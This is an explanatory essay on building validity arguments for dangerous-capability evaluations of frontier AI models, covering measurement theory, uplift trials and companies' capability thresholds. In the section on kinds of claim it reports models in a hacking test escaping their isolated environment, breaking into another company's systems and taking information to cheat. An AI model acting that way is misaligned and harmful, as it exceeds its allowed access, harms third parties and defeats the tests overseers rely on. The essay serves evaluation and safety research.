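# Validity arguments for dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier AI models

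## Why a capability score needs an argument

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Testers mostly evaluate frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper, described evaluation at the time as largely naming an undesirable behaviour and then trying to elicit it by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Testers now have many more methods. *FUSE* (2026) lists, among others, WMDP, a set of exam questions on hazardous knowledge; a study by Phuong and colleagues of hacking, self-proliferation (a model's ability to set up copies of itself) and models' reasoning about themselves; and tests in which a model works through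 realistic tasks on its own.

Developers run many of these evaluations on their own models and publish the results in system cards or technical reports. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run them too, as do independent organisations such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which built the autonomous tasks just mentioned. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies increasingly rely on outside evaluators before deploying a model, but often give them limited access, information and time.

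Capability evaluation results can affect important decisions. Several companies have written policies around capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company commits to further safety measures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) counted three such policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Microsoft has one as well. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, a model reaches Microsoft's "critical" level if it gives an expert meaningful help towards a highly dangerous novel threat, or significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and deliver a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear one. Microsoft uses its assessments to inform decisions about safeguards and deployment. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) write that benchmark scores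 also influence procurement guidelines and public policy, and they think fixed benchmarks are badly suited to informing such decisions.

Under its framework, Microsoft screens its models with ordinary benchmarks before any deeper assessment. The best models should typically score below 70% on a benchmark, and it should measure an advanced capability, such as mathematical reasoning, with enough prompts to average out the randomness in a model's answers. These are sensible conditions for a measuring instrument, but they don't establish whether a mathematics score indicates that a model could help someone build a weapon, and that requires a separate argument.

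### One exam result and several conclusions

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions on laboratory methods and on working out why an experiment went wrong, and it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a result for only 107 of the questions (38%), because the developer excluded the 172 that need images. The developer places its model, Beam, among the highest performers on the virology knowledge that the test measures, but warns against treating the result as a score on the whole exam.

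That wording is careful, but many readers will go further. If a model answers most of the 107 questions correctly, one reader might conclude from this score that it knows the answers to those questions, and another that it would do as well on similar questions it has not seen. A virologist might conclude that it could give her good advice about a failed experiment, a policy adviser that a novice in a laboratory would get further with it than with a search engine, and a company executive that it should stay unreleased. A tester needs little more than a correct answer key to support the first conclusion, but supporting the policy adviser's requires knowing what novices do in laboratories.

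### Toulmin's parts of an argument

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin devised a model for analyzing such reasoning. *GroundWork* (2026) describes it as identifying the role of each statement in an argument, whereas a logician would ask whether the argument fits a fixed form. The table shows the model's six roles for the policy adviser's conclusion.

| Part | Its job | In the virology case |
|---|---|---|
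| Grounds | Evidence for the claim | The model answered most of the 107 text questions correctly |
| Claim | The conclusion | The model could help a novice do virology in a laboratory |
| Warrant | The general rule that makes the grounds relevant to the claim | A model that can answer expert troubleshooting questions can guide a novice through the same procedures |
| Backing | Support for the warrant, as distinct from the claim | Trials in which novices with such a model do better than novices without one |
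| Qualifier | A limit on the strength or reach of the claim | "Probably"; "for novices with some scientific education" |
| Rebuttal | A condition under which the warrant would fail | The novice does not know what to ask, or the work depends on skill of hand |

Someone who moves directly from exam results to a claim about the novice has stated the grounds and the claim but left the other four rows blank. Filling them in makes disagreement more specific. For example, a critic can accept every mark on the exam and still reject the warrant. If the developer responds by adding another thousand exam questions, that strengthens the grounds but doesn't address the critic's objection.

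*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the warrant that models with high benchmark scores help novices do laboratory work. In the study, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them had internet access, and a random half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The researchers had chosen those models for their performance on biology benchmarks, which provided the grounds for expecting them to help. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

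With only nine completions, this result is weak evidence against the warrant. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, again with an interval (0.74 to 2.62) that includes no effect. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

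The trial also gives some support to the rebuttals. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for molecular cloning. Hong and colleagues point out that exams of this kind do not measure hands-on skill or whether a novice can get expert-level help from a model. The exam scores themselves are unaffected, but in mid-2025 there was only weak and mixed evidence for inferring from them what a novice could do with a model's help. A developer making that inference about a newer model needs newer evidence.

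### From the validity of tests to the validity of interpretations

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They use the term validity for the degree to which evidence and theory support a stated interpretation or use of a score. In the first half of the twentieth century, they mostly established validity by correlation. To check an entrance exam, for example, they compared its scores with a criterion, the outcome the exam was meant to predict, such as first-year college grades.

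Testers can validate a score by comparing it with a criterion when there is one. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl addressed cases where there is no criterion, or none that anyone fully trusts. They distinguished four kinds of validation. Predictive validation compares a score with a later outcome, and concurrent validation compares it with an outcome measured at about the same time. Content validation requires the tester to show that the questions are a fair sample of a defined universe of questions. Construct validation, the new kind, applies when a tester reads a score as a measure of a construct, which they defined as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

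In their invented example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the tester only wants to predict sweating, she need only report the coefficient and describe the experiment. If she claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, people can reasonably ask whether it measures academic ambition instead, since ambitious students would sweat too. To answer, she needs to check whether the scores agree with friends' ratings of how tense the student is and with an established anxiety scale. She also needs to check that they are unrelated to social class and career plans, as they should be if the test does not measure ambition. No single correlation is enough, so she has to argue from all of them together.

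A tester who credits a model with "skill in virology" is making a claim about a construct, though people dispute how well constructs devised for humans apply to machines. The tester also lacks a criterion to check the score against, because nobody is allowed to run the real experiment and see whether it produces a weapon.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, argued that there are no separate kinds of validity. By 1989 he had combined them into a single judgement of how well evidence and reasoning support the inferences people draw from a score and the actions they take on it. He included the social consequences of using the test in that judgement. He also named two ways a test can go wrong. It can be too narrow for the construct it is meant to measure, as a virology exam may be once the questions with images are removed. Its scores can also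 reflect something other than the construct, as they would if a model lost marks for formatting its answers incorrectly.

In an example from Messick (1975), a child does badly in a spelling test that the teacher reads aloud. The teacher can report that the child failed to spell the words, but not yet that the child is unable to spell them, because the child may be deaf or bored. Someone who sees a model fail a test is in the same position. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) accordingly treats the result of a dangerous-capability test as an estimate of a lower bound on what a system can do. The claim that a model is unable to do something needs a separate warrant that a model with the ability would have shown it under the test conditions.

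### Kane's two arguments

Messick's framework was broad, and testing programmes found it hard to apply. From 1992 onwards, Michael Kane developed a more practical procedure, which is to write down the intended interpretation of the scores as an argument and then test that argument. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) gives the fullest statement of this approach and defines validation as evaluating the plausibility of claims based on the scores. So nobody can validate the Virology Capabilities Test itself, only particular claims based on its scores. A developer can try to validate the claim that the scores reflect practical virology knowledge, and may succeed without validating the further claim that a high-scoring model would help novices. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (Burstein and LaFlair, 2024) describes a general consensus that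 validity is a property of interpretations and uses.

Kane distinguishes two arguments. The interpretation/use argument sets out all the inferences and assumptions that lead from the score to the conclusion or decision. For the virology exam, these would run from the marking of the answers to performance on similar questions, then to the quality of the model's advice in a real laboratory, and then to what a novice can do with that advice. If the developer means to base a release decision on the score, the argument would also include the step to that decision. The validity argument evaluates whether the interpretation/use argument is coherent and complete, and whether each assumption is plausible given the evidence.

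*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the scheme to machine-learning benchmarks. Researchers first state the inference they intend to draw and the conditions under which it would hold, then gather evidence on whether those conditions hold. The paper also repeats Kane's warning that a more general inference needs stronger conditions, which take more evidence to support.

The two arguments can fail separately. If a developer writes "high score, therefore danger to the public" and never mentions the novice, the interpretation/use argument is incomplete, and more exam data will not complete it. If the developer lists the novice step but offers no trial, the interpretation/use argument is complete, but the validity argument lacks evidence for that step. This second problem is easier to correct because a reader can see from the list which study is missing. But as Burstein and LaFlair explain,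 the steps build on one another, so if an early assumption lacks support, the argument fails however good the evidence for the others.

Not all of Kane's colleagues accepted the division. Newton (2013), in *Two Kinds of Argument?*, concluded that there is just one argument, the validity argument. That phrase is also used loosely for the whole explicit case from score to claim. Newton has a point, since the two arguments share all their content. Still, keeping the list separate is useful because a reader can check it for gaps before seeing any data.

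Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for how people use it. Two people can agree that an AI model's score shows it gives novices real help, yet disagree about releasing the model because one of them puts more weight on the benefits to medicine. Further testing of the model for danger will not resolve their disagreement. Whether or not the word "validity" should cover both concerns, a developer who writes the finding and the decision as separate steps lets readers see which one they are disputing.

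### How often benchmark authors make the case

Few AI benchmarks come with a validity argument. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed language model benchmarks published at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of 46,114 papers, 2,189 had relevant keywords in the title or abstract. A small language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring, and the authors' claims.

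Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about four papers in ten (0.782 × 0.522) had a definition that most people in the field would accept. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and just 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some evidence for construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers, but the reviewers counted even a suggestion that a benchmark's design better captured what users want. The closest thing to support for inferring laboratory ability from exam scores was a comparison with a more realistic setting, which 31.2% of the papers included.

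Bean and colleagues apply their review's checklist to GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school mathematics problems. They find it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but are more doubtful of the GSM8K paper's broader interpretation of it as a measure of "logical reasoning". This is consistent with Kane's approach, because the same questions support one interpretation better than the other.

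These percentages call for caution because two reviewers read the same paper in only 46 cases, and their agreement beyond chance was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect). A larger limitation is that the corpus ends in 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, as many dangerous-capability evaluations are. The 53.4% figure therefore applies to academic benchmarks and is at best weak evidence about the evaluations that companies use to decide on a release. Those evaluations could be better than the academic ones. Bean and colleagues, for example, cite the work of Phuong and colleagues as a model of clear definition. They also praise it for running tasks repeatedly and finding that the highest scores came from answers the models rarely gave, which showed that the models could do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed on a given try.

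According to an older count cited by Weidinger and colleagues, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations as of December 2023 considered how people and models interact. This omission is the gap in the virology case, because the policy adviser's claim is entirely about such an interaction.

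## Stating the claim the score is meant to support

A developer who wants to argue from a score should first state the conclusion precisely enough that it could be shown wrong. "The model poses low biological risk" is too vague because it doesn't specify who might misuse the model, what they would be trying to make, or what number counts as "low". Even if a student later used the model to grow a dangerous virus, the developer could still say the risk had been low.

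The seven fields in the table turn such a sentence into a testable claim. The entries describe an invented model, with a setting taken from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

| Field | What the developer has to settle | Entry for the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Which release, with which tools, and with its filters on or off | Release 2.1 with web search, safety classifiers off |
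| Actor and skill | Who uses the model and what they already know | Adults with minimal laboratory experience |
| Task | An outcome that an examiner can recognise | A fixed sequence of harmless steps that model the building of a virus |
| Resources and time | Equipment, money, computation and duration | An equipped laboratory and eight weeks |
| Comparison tools | What the same people would use instead | The internet, but no language model |
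| Success rate | The number at which the claim fails | At most double the comparison group's rate |
| Period of validity | When the claim lapses | Six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model or its tools |

The full claim is that, for the next six months, adults with minimal laboratory experience who have eight weeks, an equipped laboratory and release 2.1 with its classifiers off will complete the sequence at no more than double the rate of similar adults who have only the internet. A trial large enough to rule out chance would refute this if the first group completed the sequence three times as often as the second.

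The new claim is much narrower than the old one and does not cover trained virologists, teams or toxins. A developer who wants to say "low biological risk" needs several claims like it, plus a reason to think that together they cover the likely routes to harm. The old claim needed the same support, but it was too vague for a reader to see that.

The first field matters because a test with the classifiers on measures both the model's ability and the classifiers' success at blocking it. If someone later finds a way past the classifiers, the result no longer applies. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) lists further conditions that researchers should fix in advance because they can change the result: how familiar the users are with the model, what software surrounds it, how much computation it uses on each answer, whether anyone has trained it further for the task, and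 whether users can learn over repeated sessions. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would add the bottleneck that the model removes and the physical constraints that remain, such as the need for centrifuges even after a model has explained uranium enrichment.

### Four kinds of claim

The success-rate field also determines what kind of claim the developer is making. The easiest claim to prove is that the model can do the task at least once. One success is enough, provided that the examiner marked it correctly, nobody helped, and the model did not find the answer somewhere. Testers have to check that last condition. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's preliminary account as reported by CSIS, models in a hacking test escaped the isolated test environment, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information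 that helped them cheat. A good score earned by cheating would not show that the models could do the tasks in the test, but the break-in itself was a single success that proved they could attack a real company.

A claim that the model does the task reliably requires repeated attempts on varied versions of the task. If the model succeeds in nine of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying success rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%. This result supports the claim that the model succeeds more often than not, but doesn't establish that it succeeds nine times in ten. How much reliability matters depends on the consequences of failure. If a model breaks into a network on 5% of independent tries, an attacker who makes 20 tries has a 64% chance of at least one success, so long as the failures do not alert anyone. Reliability matters more to somebody growing a virus, who may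 spend weeks and scarce materials on each attempt.

A claim of uplift, meaning that the model lets people do more than they could with other tools, requires a comparison group. If a novice succeeds with the model, testers learn little about uplift until they know how often similar novices succeed without it.

The fourth claim, that the model cannot do the task, is the hardest to support. One success is enough for the first kind of claim, which requires only that some attempt succeed. An inability claim covers every attempt, with every prompt, tool and amount of computation that the stated conditions allow, and testers can run only some of them. A model with a 1% chance of success per try will still fail 100 independent tries in a row 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). More tries lower that probability but never to zero, and testers who repeat one prompt learn nothing about a better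 prompt that nobody thought of. So a careful developer claims only that the model succeeds less often than a stated rate when testers use stated methods. The evidence has to include a count of failures and a reason to believe that attackers could not get much better results from the model than the testers did.

### Defining and measuring uplift

Vaccaro and colleagues define harmful capability uplift as "the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm" that comes from having the model, compared with search engines and other ordinary tools. They measure it as a ratio:

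U = HAI / H

Here HAI is the performance of people working with the model and H is the performance of people working without it. A U of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a U of 5 means people do five times as well with it.

They also want testers to run the model alone, to show whether the person adds anything. Suppose novices succeed 2% of the time, novices with the model 30%, and the model alone 30%. Then U is 15, but the novice contributes only the request. Vaccaro and colleagues use a second ratio, S = HAI / max(H, AI), which divides the success rate of the person and model together by the higher of their separate rates. Here S is 1. A developer of such a model should worry about who can access it, since the user's skill hardly matters.

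The uplift ratio, U, doesn't show the baseline success rate. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a U of 5, though the first adds four successes per thousand attempts and the second adds 400. Vaccaro and colleagues see the ratio's lack of units as an advantage because it lets researchers compare accuracy, speed and even subjective quality scores. This goes too far for quality scores, because "twice as good" is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero.

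When H is zero, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny, since someone who could not do the task at all now can. In a small trial, though, H can be zero by chance. If the model makes no difference and exactly one person succeeds in a trial the size of Hong and colleagues', the chance that this person is in the group with the model, making U infinite, is about one half. Stating both success rates next to the ratio guards against misreading such a result.

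A developer who wants to claim that uplift is small needs more than a trial that found no significant difference, because a trial with few participants will often miss a real difference. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers name in advance the smallest effect that would matter and claim safety only if the data exclude effects that large. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting that smallest effect, because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than a false alarm.

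Their example of a smallest effect worth worrying about is a U of 5. In Hong and colleagues' trial, U was 0.79, with an interval that reached 2.62. That trial supports the claim that the models gave novices no worrying help with the core tasks if the limit is 5, but not if it is 2, as in the table above. A developer who chooses the limit after seeing the results can therefore choose the conclusion.

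### How three companies word their thresholds

Companies face the same problem when they write capability thresholds. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it "provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and the result is "additional expected harm at severe scale". This wording identifies the actors, and a footnote gives the baseline for comparison, "without generative AI". The wording does not specify how much uplift is enough or what happens in the reference scenarios.

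"Expected harm" is hard to test because it depends on how many people try to build a weapon, how much the model raises each one's chance of success, and how much damage a success does. A trial with novices can only inform the second factor. Two analysts could accept the same trial and still disagree about the threshold because they have different estimates of how many people would try to build such a weapon. The company's threshold for cyber attack also refers to additional expected harm at severe scale, resulting from "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks", but does not specify an attacker.

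Because the baseline excludes generative AI, a model can reach the critical level even if it adds nothing to what a rival's free model already offers. When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model, however, it may consider what other public models can do. Anyone who claims "uplift" should therefore specify whether the comparison is with having no generative AI or with having other public models.

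OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High capability, which "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", from Critical capability, which "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". These phrases alone do not establish when a pathway counts as new. If a model carries out a familiar kind of attack on thousands of networks at once, readers could disagree about whether that is amplification or unprecedented. Vaccaro and colleagues also quote an OpenAI commitment to track whether models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats. That wording specifies who is being helped and implies a comparison with what they could do without the model, but leaves "meaningful" to judgement. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for including almost nothing on the evaluations themselves,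 so readers must look in the system cards to see how OpenAI tests for a level.

A capability threshold can be ambiguous even when it includes a number. In February 2026 Anthropic described its threshold for AI research as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to the company's log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities advance or the productivity of researchers. In April the company specified that it meant the first. If experiments have to wait for scarce chips, engineers who write code twice as fast may not produce better models twice as fast. A survey of engineers' productivity would therefore be direct evidence under the second reading but only weak evidence under the first.

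Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons. A claim that a model is below Anthropic's threshold therefore has to include the versions of both the policy and the model.

Google DeepMind's threshold for automating AI research comes closest to a complete claim, because it specifies the workplace, the task and the budget. A model reaches it if, at about the same cost, it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that tries to make AI more capable. But "any team" could mean every team or at least one. On the first reading, which is the more natural, a model stays below the threshold if there is a single team it cannot replace. The company's lower threshold, for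 accelerating research, applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially. A test run before the model goes into use cannot confirm that this has happened.

Some wordings describe the state of the evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was about to release. Similarly, a model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for stealth and situational awareness when the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Neither statement implies that the model has or lacks the ability, and either could be true of a model that nobody had tested. The wording is still useful in practice, because a developer that tests badly has to take precautions and cannot treat its own ignorance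 as reassurance.

### Criterion or construct

The task field can contain a list of procedures or a phrase such as "skill in virology", and these lead to different kinds of claims. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish claims about a criterion, which people can measure directly, from claims about a construct. Their example is an AI system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. One could claim that the system will also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, which anybody with the textbook could check. The claim that it has reached expert human reasoning in mathematics is about a construct, and human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems hardly test.

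Salaudeen and colleagues propose that a developer ask three questions about a claim: whether it concerns a criterion or a construct, whether it concerns the same property that the test measured, and whether the argument for it relies on the score directly or on a construct inferred from the score. The virology exam could support a claim about novices with either kind of argument. For the direct argument, the developer needs evidence that novices did better with models that scored higher on the exam. For the indirect argument, the developer argues that the exam measures skill in virology and that a model with this skill can help a novice. The indirect argument has more steps to defend, but if it holds, it also applies to laboratory tasks that nobody has tried with a model yet.

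They also warn against discarding a benchmark just because it doesn't measure the construct named in its title. Olympiad scores that are poor evidence of reasoning may still be good evidence of skill at textbook algebra.

Choosing a criterion solves less of the problem for weapons than for mathematics, because nobody is allowed to test performance on the dangerous task itself. The developer can choose a harmless criterion, such as the sequence of steps in the table, and measure it directly, but must still justify inferring performance on the dangerous task from performance on the harmless one.

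### Whether a capability claim needs a theory of the capability

Scholars disagree about what makes a claim about a construct valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) summarises the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account in two conditions: the attribute has to exist, and differences in it have to cause the differences in scores. For the virology exam, skill in virology would have to exist in the model, and more of it would have to produce higher marks.

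Freiesleben, a philosopher of science, thinks this requirement is too strong for language models. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have traced narrow things, such as the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge or the procedure for addition, but have found nothing comparable for reasoning in general. A defender of the causal account could instead define a capability as a pattern of behaviour, but the account would then no longer be causal, since doing well on one kind of task does not cause a model to do well on another.

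Freiesleben proposes returning to Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network, a theory of how a construct relates to tasks, outcomes and other constructs. The construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so researchers don't have to find it inside the model. To measure reasoning, a researcher would first adopt a theory, and Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which reasoning covers narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence. In his worked example, reasoning should rise with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. The researcher then builds a benchmark for each narrow task, checks that independent benchmarks of the same task agree, combines them into a reasoning score, and compares the correlations across many models with those the theory predicts. A network for skill in virology might predict close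 agreement with experts' ratings of a model's laboratory advice and a weaker relation to its scores in law.

Cattell–Horn–Carroll is a theory of human cognitive abilities, and Freiesleben accepts that the right network for language models may look different. When the correlations contradict the theory, there is no rule for deciding whether the theory or the benchmark is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, which is reasonable while benchmarks are poor but also makes the theory hard to refute. Borsboom objects that few, if any, psychological terms have a place in a network that identifies them unambiguously. Freiesleben answers that psychologists could never test the same people on enough tasks to build a rich network, whereas anyone can run another benchmark on the same model.

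Someone who wants only a narrow prediction can reply that all this is unnecessary. Freiesleben acknowledges that Kane distinguished observable attributes from theoretical constructs and connected networks with the latter. If the developer of release 2.1 claims only that novices will complete the harmless sequence at no more than double the usual rate, a good trial is enough to test the claim, and nobody has to define skill in virology.

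That reply is right about the trial, but the trial informs a decision about a different task. Vaccaro and colleagues offer a way to extend a prediction without naming a construct. Researchers would place tasks in a space of measured similarities and, before extending the prediction to the dangerous task, show that results on the proxy, the safe stand-in task, predict results on other tasks nearby. They suggest requiring the proxy to explain more than 25% of the variation in new data, so a proxy could pass while leaving almost three quarters unexplained. That is a loose standard for a decision about weapons. The researchers also have to choose which similarities count, and that choice is already a small theory. A developer therefore probably needs some theory to extend the prediction to the dangerous task, but it can be a theory about the tasks, such as which laboratory steps novices fail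 at and why, rather than about the model's abilities.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Researchers can use correlations to test what claims about constructs imply. Measures of the same construct should agree, which psychologists call convergent validity, and measures of different constructs should agree less, which is discriminant validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted both tests to 56 benchmarks run on 53 models. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, based mainly on what its creators set out to measure. Then they ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated how well the rankings agreed for every pair of benchmarks. The main analysis used 48 benchmarks, after they excluded four on which the models' scores were too similar and four on which the answer format distorted the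 rankings.

The capability benchmarks did well on the convergent test but badly on the discriminant test. Rankings on two reasoning benchmarks agreed, but rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often agreed just as well. Summarisation was the only capability that could be distinguished from the others. Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in the answers to individual questions. They predicted held-out answers on pairs of benchmarks, first assuming one underlying ability for both and then assuming two. Adding the second ability improved accuracy by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

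Many safety benchmarks failed the convergent test. Rankings from different benchmarks of bias often had near-zero or negative correlations with each other, as did rankings from benchmarks of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content. Because a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things, Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are bad.

Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers classified scoring format only by whether a language model did the grading, a shared concept no longer predicted higher agreement. If two virology tests agree and the same kind of automated grader scored both, some of the agreement may come from the grader.

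One likely reason for the weak discrimination is that some models are better than others at nearly everything. Desai and colleagues tested open models with between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size), and they acknowledge that their analysis does not remove the effect of general ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the "capabilities" researchers extract from benchmark results using psychologists' standard methods are often stand-ins for model size. Similarly, in a school with pupils from five to fifteen, spelling and arithmetic scores would rise together because both rise with age, even though they are different skills. When Kearns included size in his statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared and the model predicted results on unseen benchmarks better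 than a method based on size trends.

Desai and colleagues left out tasks with more than one exchange and tasks that need human markers, so their results do not extend to the long interactive tests common in dangerous-capability work. The results do suggest that before claiming an exam measures skill in virology in particular, a developer should check whether the exam's scores agree with other measures of virology more than model size and general ability would explain. A general measure might be enough to support a prediction that stronger models help novices more. But it would fail for a model whose developer had removed virology texts from the training data, because that model could lose much of its skill in virology while keeping its high scores in mathematics and law. Only a test that separates virology from general ability would detect the loss.

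## Setting out the inferences between score and claim

Suppose a developer builds a simulated network like that of a small accounting firm. To complete the exercise, a model has to break into a web server that lacks a security update, steal a password from it, use the password to reach the file server, and copy the client records. The model works alone, with a fixed prompt, a fixed set of hacking tools and 10 hours per run. It fails all 10 runs, and the developer claims that the model cannot on its own carry out such an attack on a small company.

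The developer saw ten failures in one simulation, but the claim covers every attempt on any small company. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's method, names four inferences that link an observation to a decision. Scoring turns what happened into a score. Generalization treats the score as a sign of how the model would do across the test setting, and extrapolation treats it as a sign of how the model would do in the real world. The last inference applies the result to a decision. An inability claim needs a fifth inference, labeled the inability inference in the table, that a model that failed when the testers used it would fail no matter who used it.

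| Inference | Warrant | Backing the developer offers | Strongest rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from ten logs to ten failures | A run ends without the client records only if the model was not good enough to get them | Two engineers read all ten logs and agree with every mark | A tool crashed in some of the runs |
| Generalization: from ten failures to a low success rate on this and similar networks | The ten runs are a fair sample of such runs | Every run started afresh, and the developer chose the exercise before seeing any results | All ten runs used one network and one prompt, so a single obstacle could explain every failure |
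| Inability: from a low success rate in the tests to a low rate with any set-up | If better prompts, tools or training could get the model through, the testers would have found them | Three engineers spent two weeks improving the prompt and tools on practice networks | An attacker spends longer, or adds a tool that the testers did not try |
| Extrapolation: from the exercise to real small companies | A model that cannot complete the exercise cannot attack a real company by any route | A security consultant judges the network typical of small firms | Attackers can enter many firms with a leaked password, which the exercise does not test |
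| Decision: from inability to release without extra safeguards | A model that cannot attack small companies unaided needs no extra safeguards against cyber attack | The developer's policy requires them only for models that can | The model may still help a person to attack |

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka write the general form of such an argument as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I. In the example, M is the ten failures and A is the set of warrants. When the evidence for an assumption is weak, they recommend narrowing the conclusion and then going through the argument again.

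### Scoring and generalization

A fault in scoring can make a failure meaningless. If a hacking tool crashes in the third hour, the log ends without the client records and a marking program scores the run as a failure, although the model never had a proper attempt. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) asks benchmark designers to describe, justify and support every design choice. It divides scoring into extracting evidence from each response and accumulating that evidence across responses. Here the developer extracts one fact from each run, whether the model copied the records, and accumulates the results into "0 out of 10".

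Both operations can discard information the claim depends on. Suppose the model reached the file server in eight of the runs but could not open the folder with the records. The count would still be 0 out of 10, but a slightly better tool might turn those eight failures into successes. A developer who wants to argue that the model lacks the capability should therefore report how far each run got.

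A scoring rule can be perfectly consistent and still misrepresent skill. ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, has a rule that gives a model five guesses per photograph. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* points out that, for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a model that answers "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full marks, while one that names two other breeds of schnauzer gets none.

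Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together are enough for generalization: the test data are independent of the model, the cases are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Under these conditions, the average score approaches the score the model would get over an unlimited number of cases.

Researchers usually worry that the test data is not independent of the model, because a model trained on the test questions will score too high. This matters less for a claim of inability, since a model that fails after seeing the answers would presumably fail without them. The more serious risk is that a developer tries several exercises and reports only the one the model fails. The developer in the example guards against this by choosing the exercise in advance.

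Independence between the runs is harder to defend. If the tool for stealing passwords doesn't work on that server, it will fail every time, and ten failures provide little more information than one. Even ten independent failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 26% (at 95% confidence). Repeating the exercise on a single network also cannot show how much the result varies between networks. To measure that variation, the developer has to state rules for generating networks and then sample several.

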